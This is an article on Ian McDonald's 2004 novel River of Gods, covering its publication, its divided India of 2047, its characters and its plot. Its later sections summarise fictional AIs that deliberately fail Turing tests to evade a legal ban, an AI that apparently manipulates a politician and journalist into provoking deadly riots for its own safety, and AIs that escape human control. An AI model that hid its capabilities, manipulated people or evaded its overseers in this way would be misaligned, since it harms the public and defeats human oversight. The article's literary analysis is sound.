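# Ian McDonald's River of Gods (2004): plot, structure and reception

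## The book and its divided India of 2047

*River of Gods* is a science fiction novel by Ian McDonald, a British writer who lives in Belfast. Simon & Schuster published it in Britain in June 2004. The story takes place in August 2047, a hundred years after independence, in an India that has broken up into about a dozen states. The monsoon has failed, two of the new states are close to war over the water of the Ganges, and the law forbids artificial intelligences above a set level. The plot follows about ten characters, most of them in the holy city of Varanasi or on their way there. The book won the British Science Fiction Association's award for best novel, and McDonald later set a volume of short stories in the same future.

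The British trade paperback almost certainly came out in June 2004, although a January date also circulates. The American trade magazine Locus indexed the same paperback, under the same ISBN, as a June book of 583 pages at £12.99, and noted that the publisher had announced a hardcover which the indexers had not seen. The critic David Langford (2004) entered a second proof copy on 12 June in *Ansible Books Received, 2004*, his dated log of what publishers sent him. Publishers send proofs to reviewers before the finished book is released, so one would be unlikely to arrive five months after the paperback had reached the shops.

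The novel did not appear in the United States until March 2006, when Pyr published it as a 599-page hardcover. In Britain, McDonald recalled in SFFWorld's *Interview with Ian McDonald*, shops stacked it at the front as mainstream fiction, and many people bought it as such. Pyr instead marketed it to science fiction readers, which suited McDonald because he had been out of print in the United States for ten years and needed to rebuild his readership there. Gollancz has since added the book to SF Masterworks, its series of classics, as Zeno Agency, which represents McDonald, announced in *Ian McDonald’s RIVER OF GODS is a now a SF Masterwork!*.

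### Why India

McDonald moved from Manchester to Northern Ireland at the age of five and has lived there ever since. He sold his first story to a Belfast magazine. His first novel, *Desolation Road* (1988), about a town on a far-future Mars, won a Locus Award, and *King of Morning, Queen of Day* (1991), a fantasy, won the Philip K. Dick Award. In the Chaga books (1995 to 2000), alien vegetation spreads across East Africa. McDonald says his turn away from Western settings began with those books, and he continued it with the India of *River of Gods*.

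McDonald got the idea over a long lunch in 1999 with his agent, John Parker, and his editor at the time, John Jarrold. In Locus' *Ian McDonald* (2006), he said they were praising Rudyard Kipling's *Kim* when he asked why nobody had written a science-fictional equivalent, a wide-scale book set in India. Jarrold replied that it was McDonald's job to do it. In a later account, Lightspeed's *Ian McDonald*, they were discussing *A Suitable Boy*, *The God of Small Things* and *Midnight's Children*. The two accounts may both be true, but the later one better explains the novel's form. McDonald wanted to write a big social novel in which a new technology works its way through a whole society. He returned to John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar* as a science-fiction model because it had struck him as a teenager as one of the first futures that felt lived in.

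McDonald chose India partly because science fiction writers had written plenty about China and Japan but almost nothing about India. He told Lightspeed that he "saw a gap in the market". British Asian music and style were also in fashion in Britain at the time. But call centres seem to have caught his imagination. Western companies were moving their telephone work to India, where staff took British names and watched old episodes of *EastEnders* and *Coronation Street* so that they could chat with customers on hold. McDonald told Locus that he read about this and concluded "that's where the future is going".

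Belfast also influenced McDonald's writing. He regards Northern Ireland as England's last colony, with its own nationalists, unionists and terrorists, and says this made it natural for him to write about empire from the side of the colonised. People in Northern Ireland learn to read a stranger's religion from thousands of small signs, and in the worst years a mistake could be fatal. McDonald credits that upbringing with giving him a feel for the unspoken rules of other societies. He also says he is drawn to places where two religions press against each other, because the tension produces a story. Bharat, the state at the centre of *River of Gods*, is such a place, with a Hindu majority, a Muslim minority and a nationalist movement on the streets.

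McDonald began his research in 1999 and started writing in 2003, after a trip that took in the usual tourist stops, three days sailing down the Ganges to Varanasi and camping on sandbars, and then Nepal. The trip coincided with that year's cricket World Cup final between India and Australia, and cricket recurs throughout the book. In CCLaP's *An interview with Ian McDonald* (2023), he describes how he generally researches a country. He reads its newspapers and tries to guess what its government will do next, cooks the food, follows the teams, learns some of the language, and takes thousands of photographs of boring things, including what petrol stations have on sale. He estimates that he never uses nine-tenths of what he gathers, but the rest has to convince readers that he has been there.

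### From failed rains to the edge of war

The story's date, 15 August 2047, is the centenary of both independence and partition, when the British divided their Indian empire into India and Pakistan. In the novel the subcontinent has divided again. Pyr's summary gives twelve "semi-independent" nations and one and a half billion people, while the original British synopsis, which the bookseller Blackwell's still carries, puts the population at nearly two billion.

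The novel does not give a history of India's break-up. Green Man Review's *Ian McDonald's River of Gods* complained, fairly, that McDonald only alludes to much of his background and never makes clear where the borders run. He tends to mention the politics in passing. In the first chapter, which Worlds Without End's *River of Gods* page prints in full, traffic crosses a pontoon bridge that British army engineers built "in the nation before the nation before this one". The present nation is Bharat, so the phrase refers to the Raj, which came before India.

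Three of the new states matter to the plot, and they lie along the Ganges. Awadh, with its capital at Delhi, is furthest upstream, followed by Bharat, with its capital at Varanasi, and then Bangla, the former Bengal, on the coast at the Bay of Bengal. Sharing the river was a domestic matter when India was one country, but after the split an upstream state can control how much water reaches its neighbours.

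When the book opens, the monsoon has not come for three years, which Green Man Review attributes to climate change. The gangster Shiv, wading in the river at Varanasi, has never seen it so low, and mourners have to carry their dead across cracked mud to reach the water. Traders sell drinking water from tankers and goatskins, by the bottle or by the sip. A hotel pays five Brahmin priests twenty thousand rupees a month each to perform the evening fire ritual on the riverbank, and the priests use it to pray for rain.

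During this drought, Awadh has dammed the Ganges upstream of Varanasi, at Kunda Khadar. Irenees' *Happy Birthday, India!*, an Indian review on a peace-studies website, says the dam is meant to supply drinking water. People in Varanasi are outraged because it takes the last of the river's flow and because Hindus worship the river as a goddess, Ganga Mata, or Mother Ganges. McDonald's narration, taking the city's point of view, describes the dam as "blasphemous". Protesters hang out banners demanding that the river run free.

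Gautham Shenoy's *What'll India look like in 2047* (2016), a column for an Indian technology site, describes Awadh massing its troops, while Irenees describes the drought pushing Bharat towards a fight. McDonald's own summary for SFFWorld adds a political motive. Bharat's prime minister, Sajida Rana, lets herself be drawn into a water war to save her career and her government from a Hindu fundamentalist party. Rana, whose government does not survive the book, is politically weak, which explains why Bharat's fear over the empty river might turn into an attack.

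Bangla is towing a giant iceberg from Antarctica into the Bay of Bengal. Danny Yee's hostile review, also titled *River of Gods* (2006), describes this as an attempt to change the weather, and Green Man Review describes it as a bid to kick-start a new monsoon. The scheme makes some physical sense, since the South Asian monsoon depends on hot land drawing in wet air from a cooler sea, and chilling the sea ought to strengthen that pull. Some in Varanasi think of the iceberg as a store of fresh water, and one street seller asks his customers whether they suppose the Banglas will spare Bharat a drop.

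### The people of Bharat

The plot draws on several changes in Indian society, the first of which is a shortage of women. For decades parents have aborted female foetuses in order to have sons, and by 2047 men outnumber women by four to one, according to the novel's page on the website of Awful Agent, a literary agency. Sex-selective abortion does happen in India, but the real ratio has never come near that level. In the novel, country girls sign up with marriage agencies in Varanasi and scan the incomes of hopeful men on what McDonald calls "the databases of the desperate". One of the viewpoint characters is the country-born wife of a city official.

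Rich parents can now choose much more than a child's sex. Genetic engineers sell them children who are free of disease, age at half the normal rate and live twice as long. Publishers Weekly describes these children as a new caste, and Bharat calls them Brahmins, after the old priestly caste. Because they age so slowly, a grown man or woman with full adult rights may have the body of a child. Green Man Review said that McDonald had invented them for no apparent reason except as a foil to the nutes. That criticism has some force as a point about plotting, but the Brahmins fit the book's society well enough, since the surplus of sons and the engineered heirs both come from families with money and a clinic that will give them what they ask for.

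Nutes are people who have been surgically made neither male nor female. Their pronoun is "yt", and they speak of having "stepped away" from gender. McDonald describes them as a third sex that does not have sex. People in Bharat regard them with fascination and disgust, so anyone who wants to start a scandal can use them to do it.

N. K. Jivanjee (reviewers spell the name in several ways), who leads the Hindu nationalist opposition, is best placed to benefit from scandal. His followers, the Shivaji, fill the streets, and he tours in a huge chariot like those that carry images of gods at temple festivals. Anger over the drought brings him crowds. He also has an easy target in Rana's closest adviser, Shaheen Badoor Khan, the only Muslim in her government.

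An aeai ("AI" spelled as it sounds) is any artificial intelligence, from household software to minds far beyond the human. Officials called Krishna Cops hunt and destroy the illegal ones, but most aeais are legal and so familiar that hardly anyone remarks on them. The best loved appear in *Town and Country*, Bharat's most popular soap opera. They play both the characters and the celebrity actors who supposedly portray them, because the public follows the gossip as closely as the show. This invention seems to follow from the call-centre workers studying *Coronation Street*, though Bharat now makes its own soap. Poorer citizens meet the technology in rougher forms. Shiv, who is deep in debt, has to watch for robot debt collectors that drop out of the sky.

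Yee noted how much else is unchanged, with Western backpackers still arriving for the usual reasons and gleaming new districts still standing beside slums. McDonald appears to have intended this. In his Varanasi of 2047, call-centre boys in clean shirts still crowd the pavements, and drivers still cross to the wrong side of the road to get round a cow.

### Varanasi and the title

Hindus go to Varanasi to die because they believe that cremation beside the Ganges there frees the soul from the cycle of death and rebirth. They also believe that bathing in the river washes away sin. McDonald introduces the city by following a dead woman's body down the river past three places that share the site. Kashi is the ancient town of temples and burning pyres. Behind it is New Varanasi, with housing projects and corporate towers that went up as global money came in for cheap Indian labour. Farther along,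 a hundred thousand workers are building a government quarter under floodlights. Its architects call it New Sarnath, but everyone else calls it Ranapur after the ruling family, whose names are on the cultural centre, conference centre and telecom tower. There, boys who scavenge along the shore pull the body in, hoping for jewellery or gold teeth, and find that someone has cut out the woman's ovaries.

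The river of the title is first of all the Ganges, which is a goddess, a burial place, a water supply and a cause of war. Shenoy uses the phrase in this sense, while the synopsis that Zeno Agency quotes for the Gollancz edition applies it to the whole country, "a civilization in flux". A further meaning comes from McDonald's thinking about artificial intelligence. He told Lightspeed that he was unconvinced by the usual picture of it as a small human mind in a box, because a mind without a body would have evolved under quite different pressures. He found another picture in Hinduism, in which small gods combine into larger ones, and those into larger ones still, up to the three great gods. He thought a vast intelligence might be built the same way, from thousands of lesser ones, none of them fully aware of belonging to it.

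## The viewpoint characters and how their stories meet

The main characters of *River of Gods* go about their own business, and none of them can see the larger story that their actions add up to. McDonald writes in the third person, stays close to one character's thoughts at a time, and names that character in the chapter heading. *EPS Review #115* (2005) notes that the first nine chapters follow nine different people. According to *River of Gods* (2014), on the blog Randomalex, Part One introduces every main character except Parvati, the policeman's wife. The ninth chapter is therefore probably hers. After that, each chapter follows between one and three characters, according to Mark Teppo's review in Strange Horizons.

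The characters' stories all take place within two or three weeks of August 2047. In *River of Gods, Ian McDonald*, Christian Sauvé calculates that each character gets about fifty pages, roughly the length of a novelette. That is enough for a story with its own crisis, but the reader has to wait a long time between instalments.

The book has five parts, whose titles come from Hinduism. Part Two is "Sat Chid Ekam Brahma", a line from a Sanskrit mantra which means roughly that Brahman, the ultimate reality, is one, and is being and consciousness. Part Four is "Tandava Nritya", the dance with which the god Shiva ends one universe and begins another. Another part, "Kalki", is named after the last incarnation of the god Vishnu, who will come on a white horse at the end of the present corrupt age to destroy the wicked. One reader on Goodreads counted nine changes of viewpoint within a hundred pages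 of "Kalki".

The stories meet in a climax of about 150 pages called "Ensemble". The other chapter headings name individuals, so this one seems to be McDonald's way of naming everybody at once. "Ensemble" is also a television term for a cast without a single star. It suits the novel because the soap opera *Town and Country* seems to be playing in the background of every story, as couchtomoon (2015) observed in *Rich and Dazzling*. Much of what happens to the characters (a neglected wife, a disputed inheritance, a husband with a secret) would fit in a soap.

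The constant cutting between characters reminded the reviewer at Stupc of John Dos Passos's 1930s trilogy *U.S.A.*, which moves between a dozen Americans and interrupts their stories with newspaper headlines, snatches of song and short biographies of famous people. McDonald probably picked up the method from John Brunner's *Stand on Zanzibar*, which had borrowed it from Dos Passos. He kept the large cast but dropped most of the collage. A reader reviewing the novel on the library catalogue LibraryCat thought McDonald was trying to rewrite Brunner's book without its experimental techniques.

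The book has a six-page glossary of Indian words and a soundtrack listing at the back. The Stupc reviewer complained that the glossary never seemed to include the word he wanted. Kriti's Book Log's *River of Gods by Ian McDonald* pointed out that McDonald uses Hindi even for ordinary things such as an alley. Shenoy found Talvin Singh, Asian Dub Foundation, A. R. Rahman and Nusrat Fateh Ali Khan on the soundtrack list, alongside Björk and Jeff Buckley.

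### Nine characters or ten

Sources count either nine or ten main characters, depending on whether they group Aj with the others. Pyr lists nine people by occupation, from the gangster to the dropout, and then introduces Aj separately as "the waif, the mind-reader, the prophet". The original British synopsis at Blackwell's has "ten people" doing "ten very different things". A LibraryCat reader noticed that one fairly important woman has no chapters of her own. This must be Aj, whom readers come to know mainly through Thomas Lull, so the novel has nine viewpoint characters and a tenth main character whom the others observe.

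| Character | Who they are | Where their story starts |
|---|---|---|
| Shiv | A small-time gangster in Varanasi | He is deep in debt and his trade is about to collapse |
| Mr Nandha | A fastidious Krishna Cop | He hunts illegal aeais and neglects his wife |
| Parvati | Nandha's wife, who comes from the country | She has no job and little company, and hires a gardener |
| Shaheen Badoor Khan | Prime Minister Sajida Rana's private secretary and closest adviser | He is secretly drawn to nutes |
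| Najia Askarzadah | A young Swedish-Afghan journalist | She wants to be there when history happens |
| Tal | A nute who designs sets for *Town and Country* | Yt has recently moved to Bharat and keeps a low profile |
| Vishram Ray | A struggling stand-up comedian in Scotland | His family calls him home to help run Ray Power |
| Lisa Durnau | An American scientist | Her government sends her to an asteroid, and then to find Lull |
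| Thomas Lull | An American scientist, Durnau's former mentor and lover | He is hiding in a village on the south Indian coast |
| Aj | A young woman looking for her biological parents | She knows things about strangers that nobody has told her |

### The trap for Shaheen Badoor Khan

N. K. Jivanjee, who is not what he appears to be, wants to bring down Sajida Rana's government. He whips up crowds from his chariot and secretly passes information to Najia, who thinks the leaks will earn her a place in history and does not realise that he is using her. Jivanjee's main obstacle is Khan, whom Shenoy calls the brains of the government. Khan is a promising target because he is a Muslim and because, though he has been married for more than twenty years, he finds nutes far more attractive than women.

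McDonald first shows this attraction from Khan's side. Early in the book, Khan notices a nute who makes him think of architecture and dancing cranes, and whose hands are "as elegant as minarets". Polk (2018), in *Abject Creatures in All the Worlds of Men*, a thesis on gender in science fiction, argues that such language turns nutes into beautiful objects without thoughts or wishes of their own. Khan does see nutes this way at this point, but McDonald soon narrates from a nute's point of view, which shows readers the thoughts and wishes that Khan misses.

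Tal's surgery took ten days. Machines kept yt skinless in a tank for three days while they rebuilt yts body, spent two more rewiring yts glands and brain, and left yt unconscious for the last five. ("Yts" is the possessive of "yt".) Tal will be paying for the surgery for most of yts life. Instead of genitals, yt has a row of studs under the skin of the forearm, which control yts hormones. Tal shares a taxi with another nute, Tranh, and lays yts bare forearm across Tranh's thigh. Tranh hesitates, then taps out the codes for arousal. McDonald compares Tal's body to a ringing sitar.

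When Tal later sits with Khan, yt makes the same gesture, letting yts forearm roll into the space between them. Khan seems surprised by the studs. Then he pushes a hand into Tal's clothes and forces a kiss on yt. Tal breaks free, runs into the night and has yts personal DJ aeai play a mix to suit a frightening evening.

Polk compares the two scenes and shows how the vocabulary changes. The studs that were "orgasm keys" with Tranh look like an animal's nipples with Khan, and Khan's movements are those of an attack. Polk finds it puzzling that the animal comparison comes in a chapter told from Tal's point of view, but it makes more sense given what Tal feels afterwards. For days yt cannot stop thinking about Khan, wonders whether this is love, and is terrified that the implants are dissolving and yts "nuteness" is leaking away. Tal had the surgery to escape gender, and a man's touch may have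 made yts body feel like an animal's again.

They meet once more, at a club, where Khan has come to end things and gives Tal a very large sum of money. A photograph taken at that moment shows the prime minister's Muslim adviser handing cash to a nute, and viewers can be expected to draw the obvious conclusion. Tal has no part in planning this. According to Polk, yt makes a good pawn because yt is new in Bharat and has no political or social importance.

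Najia exposes the affair, and Rana dismisses Khan, asking what he thought he "could do with them". He cannot bring himself to answer, but the chapter follows his thoughts, so readers learn that he never wanted to do anything with nutes. He went to the club to be among people he had always longed to become, though he would never have the courage. After the scene with Tal, Khan had looked like a powerful man exploiting someone weaker. Now he also looks like someone who has envied nutes all his life. Polk thinks both are true, and the text supports that, since Khan's envy does not make what he did to Tal any gentler.

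By this time four characters are involved in the same secret, and each knows only part of it. Tal knows about the money and the flash but not who arranged the photograph. Najia has her story but does not understand why it came to her. Khan knows why he went to the club but cannot say so. Rana can see only the damage. Only the reader has seen enough to piece the whole secret together, which is the main advantage of telling the story through so many people. Nutes take up little of the novel, as Polk remarks, but the government falls because of what happens to one of them.

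### The riots

A mob burns down the club with people inside, only fifteen pages after Rana's question in the edition Polk cites. The police find one body with a burnt tyre around its neck and another run through with a trident, Shiva's weapon. The officers handle the dead as little as possible because they believe touching a nute will pollute them.

Soon after her adviser's downfall, an assassin kills Rana and her government collapses. The scandal also sets off riots across Varanasi against Muslims and nutes. All this serves Jivanjee well, since he has been looking for a way to turn anger about the drought against Rana.

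Tal narrowly escapes a mob and goes into exile with no plan to return. Yt reflects that yt has "always known" that Bharat is a deformed society. Najia ends up in the rooms of a man named Bernard, who is furious with her for making him a target too. He tells her that she runs in shouting and expects everyone to cheer. She has to admit that she loved the danger because it felt like an action film, and she now sees that in life "the good guys can all die in the final reel". She began the book wanting to watch history being made, and by now she has helped to make some of it on somebody else's behalf.

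### Shiv's trade

In the opening chapter, Shiv stands knee-deep in the Ganges, smoking, and watches a dead woman's body float away. He tells her she is free from the cycle of rebirth. He wades back to his Mercedes, where Yogendra, a boy who was scavenging on the same shore five seasons earlier, hands him his good shoes and Italian socks. They drive into the city while Shiv nurses a chilled silver flask.

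Grant (2006) explains in *A journey into India's future* that the woman died in an operation to harvest her eggs. When the novel returns to Shiv, a new technology has made his line of business redundant, according to Yee. The woman's death no longer serves even a criminal purpose. Shiv is still in debt, and the robot collectors are still after him.

So he goes to work for people who have done better out of technology than he has. One of them hires him to abduct and interrogate an American agent, and there is a killing to prove his loyalty. As Shiv is leaving, his new employer mentions that the Americans have found something in space and have no idea what it is. This is the object Lisa Durnau has gone up to see. Until then her story has had nothing to do with the street crime of Varanasi, and a LibraryCat reader counted the remark among the moments that sent a shiver down his spine. Shiv,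 who started out selling body parts, is now caught up in a contest over a discovery he has no means of understanding. He has expected a bad end since the first chapter, where he assumes that he and Yogendra will finish up in the river, like everyone else.

### The heir to Ray Power

Vishram Ray suddenly becomes rich when his father, Ranjit, gives up the family energy company to become a sadhu, a Hindu holy man who renounces his possessions. Vishram, the youngest son, inherits a third of the company, but he has spent his time in Scotland on comedy and women, so he knows almost nothing about running it. Anders Monsen's *River of Gods* (2007), a review for the Libertarian Futurist Society, describes him as living through a version of *King Lear*, Shakespeare's play in which an old king divides his realm among his daughters and disaster follows.

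Vishram turns out to be surprisingly good at running the company. He discovers that his father and a secretive investment firm called Odeco have built a particle collider to try to draw power from other universes. Vishram takes over just as the company is about to find out whether this works. While remaking himself as a businessman, he strikes a bargain with a being that Monsen calls "a cybergod, or cyberdevil". From then on, the future of the company he inherited depends on the aeais.

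### The Nandhas and the rain

Parvati Nandha is the only main character who stays at home without a job. Randomalex thought this made sense in a country with so many more men than women, where employers favour men. Her husband hardly notices her, and her family may not be much comfort either. A mother up from the country, almost certainly Parvati's, says her son-in-law looks like one of the nutes on the television news. Her daughter is indignant, and the remark shows how casually people despise nutes, even in households that have nothing to do with them.

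Parvati hires a gardener, Krishan, to make a garden on top of the tower where she lives, and the two grow close. Krishan works from a room in his parents' house and owns a three-wheeled van and a box of tools. His name is a form of Krishna, the god whose love affairs are among the best-known stories in Hinduism. McDonald was surely aware that the name also echoes the job of Parvati's husband, who is a Krishna Cop.

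The monsoon finally breaks late in the book. Krishan stands in the downpour in the dying garden and wants more than anything to take Parvati down to the street and leave for good. She seems to be offering him that, but he cannot accept it because he still thinks of himself as a small suburban gardener who one day got a call from a beautiful woman in a tower.

In Teppo's religious reading, the characters find ways to rescue themselves from what they have done as the rain refills the river that washes away sin. This reading fits Najia and Khan, who have at least been honest with themselves, better than it fits Tal, who did nothing wrong and still has to leave. Randomalex noted that McDonald leaves some characters before their troubles are resolved, and Sauvé wanted an epilogue in which to say goodbye to them.

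Teppo makes one exception, for Mr Nandha. Nandha works with software in the form of Hindu gods, so he spends more time with the divine than anyone else in the book, but he sees nothing sacred in the minds he destroys. As his marriage fails, he devotes himself increasingly to his work, especially to hunting a single Generation Three aeai, an illegal AI far more intelligent than any human.

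## The artificial intelligences, the ancient object and the ending

The ban that Mr Nandha enforces came from the United States. According to Grant, the American government feared that artificial intelligences would outstrip their makers and perhaps destroy humanity. It passed the Hamilton Acts, which outlaw any aeai above a set level, and then threatened trade sanctions against countries that would not adopt similar limits, as Green Man Review explains. Reviewers differ over whether the ban spread by United Nations decree (Grant) or by treaty (Yee). A treaty fits the rest of McDonald's future better, because Awadh signs the Acts on a particular day and a decree would not need its signature.

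An aeai's level depends on how well it passes for human. The legal limit in the novel is probably 2.5, the level at which an aeai seems human 75 per cent of the time. Both Green Man Review and a reader on LibraryCat give this limit. Vector (2006), the critical journal of the British Science Fiction Association, gives 2.8, the level at which people mistake an aeai for a human 95 per cent of the time. But Vector was discussing two later stories set in Awadh, so 2.8 may be Awadh's own limit, or McDonald may have changed the number. Shenoy puts the limit at Level 3, but he is probably thinking of the Generation Three aeais, which are illegal under all of these limits.

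The scale becomes much less useful at Generation Three, because how often one of these aeais could pass for a person is a very poor measure of what it can do. In Strange Horizons, Teppo describes them as more than twenty thousand times above the human baseline, each made up of vast numbers of nodes acting together around the world.

A Bharati government ministry sends the Krishna Cops to hunt these minds, yet Vector notes that Generation Three aeais have taken refuge in Bharat's data-havens, which store and run what other countries forbid. Once neighbouring Awadh signs the Acts, every aeai there above the limit immediately becomes illegal, so the aeais have good reason to care who governs Bharat.

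### How Nandha hunts

Nandha's first target in the book is a minor one, which Sauvé describes as an animal-grade aeai that has become slightly too smart for its own good. A LibraryCat reader quotes from what is probably the same hunt. Nandha arrives at a factory where a panicked worker has run into the alley, shouting about a djinn, a spirit made of fire in Islamic tradition. Nandha silently corrects him, "I call it meme." He means an idea that spreads by copying itself from one mind to another, and his examples include jokes, rumours, nursery rhymes and gods. He has therefore put gods and rogue software in the same category, as things that infect people, before he has fired a shot.

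Nandha's own aeais nevertheless take the forms of the Hindu gods Saraswati, Ganesha, Kali and Indra. Shenoy points out that they are more powerful than the aeais they catch. Saraswati is the goddess of learning, Ganesha removes obstacles, Kali destroys, and Indra throws thunderbolts, so their roles suit the work of tracking an aeai through a network and killing it. Nandha also carries what Teppo calls a "god gun", which can bring down both people and machines.

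His work is called excommunication, which normally means expelling someone from a church. For software, the word also suggests cutting off communication, which an aeai that lives on a network cannot survive. A weakness of Bharat's ban on powerful aeais is that the state can enforce it only by giving its police more powerful ones.

### Why a clever aeai would fail the test

The most famous line in the book comes from an aeai, the biggest star of *Town and Country*, which tells Najia that an aeai clever enough to pass a Turing test would also be clever enough to fail one on purpose. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950 as a practical substitute for asking whether machines can think. A judge exchanges written messages with a human and a machine, both out of sight, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which.

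A machine taking Turing's test has every reason to do well, but in McDonald's India an aeai that scores too high is destroyed. An aeai that understands the law will therefore give a few stupid answers to stay below the limit. Testing can then catch only an aeai that is intelligent enough to break the law but not intelligent enough to know about it, as the one in the factory seems to be. Each round of enforcement also leaves behind the aeais that are best at hiding their intelligence. Since no test will reveal a Generation Three, a Krishna Cop who wants to find one has to look for its effects on the world.

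Shenoy observes that Najia misses the importance of what she has heard. She is talking to a soap actor, whom nobody expects to be hiding a superior mind. Goodreads' *Turing Test Quotes* lists the line on its own, with "AI" in place of the novel's spelling. Out of context, it reads as a general warning about testing machines, and readers miss the joke that the speaker is describing itself.

### The mind behind the soap opera

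*Town and Country* and all its players turn out to be parts of a single superintelligent aeai. Vector explains that this aeai uses the show to learn how humans turn their lives into stories. The show suits this purpose because millions of viewers react to every marriage and betrayal. They also follow the actors' supposed private lives, so the aeai can watch them respond to both what they believe is fiction and what they believe is fact.

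This is close to the composite mind that McDonald modelled on the Hindu gods. Irenees adds that the main aeai calls itself Brahman, which would give the title of Part Two a second, more literal meaning.

One of the aeai's figures tells Najia, "I am made of memory", and asks how that makes it different from her. She has no good answer. Later the aeai shows her scenes from her childhood that she had suppressed. Near the end of the book Najia decides that it did this out of "genuine, touching" curiosity, though the act looks at first like cruelty or a trick to keep her occupied. The aeai consists entirely of made-up stories, and it wanted something it could be sure it had not made up. Najia had the opposite problem, because she had been treating real events as an action film.

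N. K. Jivanjee is almost certainly another of the aeai's characters. Teppo calls him mysterious, and Monsen includes among the main characters "possibly the most powerful AI of them all", which pulls many strings at once. Jivanjee is the one manipulating Najia. An aeai that already runs a cast of invented celebrities could easily add an invented politician, and control of the opposition would help it protect the data-havens. It would also know what kind of story to give the press. The scandal that brings down Shaheen Badoor Khan, with its secret longing, meeting in a club and incriminating photograph, resembles a soap plot.

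### The Tabernacle

Lisa Durnau, a physicist at the University of Kansas, has no part in these events until the CIA sends her into space. An official named Daley Suarez-Martin tells her that an asteroid, Darnley 285, is on course to hit the Earth. It has been on such a course before and has always missed, because an unidentified force keeps adjusting its orbit so that it stays the same distance from the planet.

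An almost perfect grey sphere, the Tabernacle, lies at the centre of the asteroid. The scientists at first thought it might be the remnant of a black hole. In the Bible, the tabernacle is the tent where God is present among the Israelites as they journey through the desert. Irenees mentions that the scientists talk of invoking God to explain what they have found.

Sources disagree about the sphere's age. George V. Reilly's short 2015 review says the images it carries are seven billion years old, while other summaries say the sphere is eight billion years old. Both figures are consistent with Green Man Review's description of the asteroid as older than the Solar System, which formed about 4.6 billion years ago. Shenoy describes the sphere as older than the known universe, which is about 13.8 billion years old, and this contradicts the other figures.

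The images show four people who are alive in 2047. They are Lisa Durnau, Thomas Lull and two people the Americans do not know, Mr Nandha and Aj. Even if an alien civilisation made the ancient sphere, that would not explain how the aliens knew what Lisa would look like. Lull disappeared four years earlier, apparently after losing the fight against the laws restricting aeais. Lisa has to find him, identify the two strangers and work out why all four appear in the images.

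Lull is also the person most likely to understand the answer. He created Alterre, a simulation in which life on Earth evolves along a different path. Lisa, who knows it well, has noticed a catastrophe building inside it. Alterre shows that a computer can produce living things that no programmer designed. This helps explain Monsen's remark that the aeais think of themselves as self-created and so free of any duty to humans. If they evolved as Alterre's creatures did, nobody planned what they became, even though people wrote the software they came from.

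### Aj

Aj reaches Lull before Lisa does. She has come to the coast looking for her biological parents, and Lull leaves with her because he feels he has to protect her. In a conversation quoted by couchtomoon, she plays with marigold petals and asks him, "Have we reached the singularity?" The singularity is the point at which machines become so much more intelligent than people that nobody can predict what happens next. Lull is startled that she knows the word.

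Aj can see into strangers' lives, including their pasts and futures, and she can control machines. On the journey she stops an army of robots by raising her hand. Shenoy compares her to Neo, the hero of *The Matrix*, who can control a computer-generated world. Teppo's description of a "whispering data flow" that haunts her better explains how her powers work. In a country where machines record nearly everything, someone who could hear the network would know a lot about a stranger on a train and could probably guess what he would do next. Aj can control the robots because they are on the network too.

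According to Vector, Aj was, like the soap opera *Town and Country*, a tool for aeais trying to understand humanity. The soap opera let them study how people tell stories, but no one can learn from a story what it is like to have a body, to be lost, or to want parents, whereas Aj could learn those things by living. She did not know she was doing this for anyone else. That makes her search for her parents very sad, because the beings that can explain her had a purpose for her before she had any of her own.

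The ending would make no sense without Lisa, who brings the Tabernacle into the story, and Aj, who brings in the aeais' interest in human beings. One LibraryCat reader would have cut both characters because their stories made the novel confusing.

### The collider and the way out

Ray Power wants to produce zero-point energy, the energy that remains in a physical system in its lowest possible state. In quantum mechanics, nothing can be perfectly still, so even empty space has some. This energy can't ordinarily be used as fuel, because a system releases energy by dropping to a lower state, and there is no lower state. Ray Power hopes to get around this by reaching into other universes. The idea is presumably that a universe with a higher minimum energy than ours could release the difference.

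A LibraryCat reader suspected Jivanjee and Odeco, the firm that helped to build the collider, of manipulating everybody. Both probably worked for the aeais. The collider is worth far more to the aeais than to any shareholder, and Vishram's bargain with what Monsen called a cybergod ties the company directly to them.

The aeais want to leave. They depend on machines that people own and can switch off, in buildings that the police can raid, and Awadh's decision to sign the Hamilton Acts has left them with fewer places to go. Most reviewers avoid giving away the ending, but Monsen mentions a solution that frees the aeais from "the bonds of electricity" and says Justina Robson's novel *Silver Screen* has the same one. In *River of Gods* the way out is almost certainly the opening into another universe that Ray Power's collider makes. Late in the book, Najia remembers a fairy tale that describes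 much the same kind of opening. Its magical realms are nested like Russian dolls, each larger than the one around it, and at the centre is "a door smaller than a mustard seed but it contained whole universes".

Nandha cannot follow the aeais through that door, but he can reach Aj. He has let his marriage collapse for the sake of a single Generation Three, and he sees her as a piece of it in human form. He appears to kill her at the end of his hunt. This would explain why McDonald gave him a gun that works on people as well as machines. It would also explain a LibraryCat reader's complaint about an "unwarranted death" among the main characters, although the reader does not say whose. If the death is Aj's, she is killed because of what her makers are, although she has broken no law herself.

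In the last revelation, Shenoy discloses that the Tabernacle is an aeai construct. The aeais very likely made it after their escape and sent it back. Time in another universe need not match time in this one, so minds that left in August 2047 could leave an object here that is billions of years old. They would also know the four faces: Aj was their own creation, Lull protected her, Nandha hunted her, and Lisa came looking for an explanation. Shenoy's claim that the sphere is older than the universe is arithmetically wrong, but the sphere seems to come from outside it.

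This also explains the asteroid's puzzling orbit. Somebody wanted the sphere to stay close to Earth until people could fetch it. Lisa's journey into space, which seemed to begin the story, was a response to something the aeais had not yet done.

The book ends there. A reader at Worlds Without End found the final twist a "jarring counterpoint" to the loneliness of the human characters. The aeais send a message across universes, while Nandha and Parvati cannot talk to each other in the same flat. The contrast is strange but appears deliberate, since the aeais spent years studying how people live together and the human characters struggle to do it.

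### Whether Nandha was right

Teppo faults Nandha for treating something sacred as only a threat. Najia meets the same kind of mind and, though it mistreats her, still recognises that it was curious about her. Nandha is never curious about what he destroys. He decided at the factory that it was a kind of infection, and he never changes his mind.

Yet McDonald gives Nandha, the policeman, a strong case that the aeais are too dangerous to leave at large. Monsen says they are as indifferent to human concerns as people are to ants. If Jivanjee belongs to them, they also set off the scandal that led to the riots, and people burned to death in the club. The aeais may not have wanted those deaths, but they were willing to set a crowded city against its minorities for their own safety. Calling them sacred does little to weaken Nandha's case, since Kali and Shiva are also sacred and both destroy.

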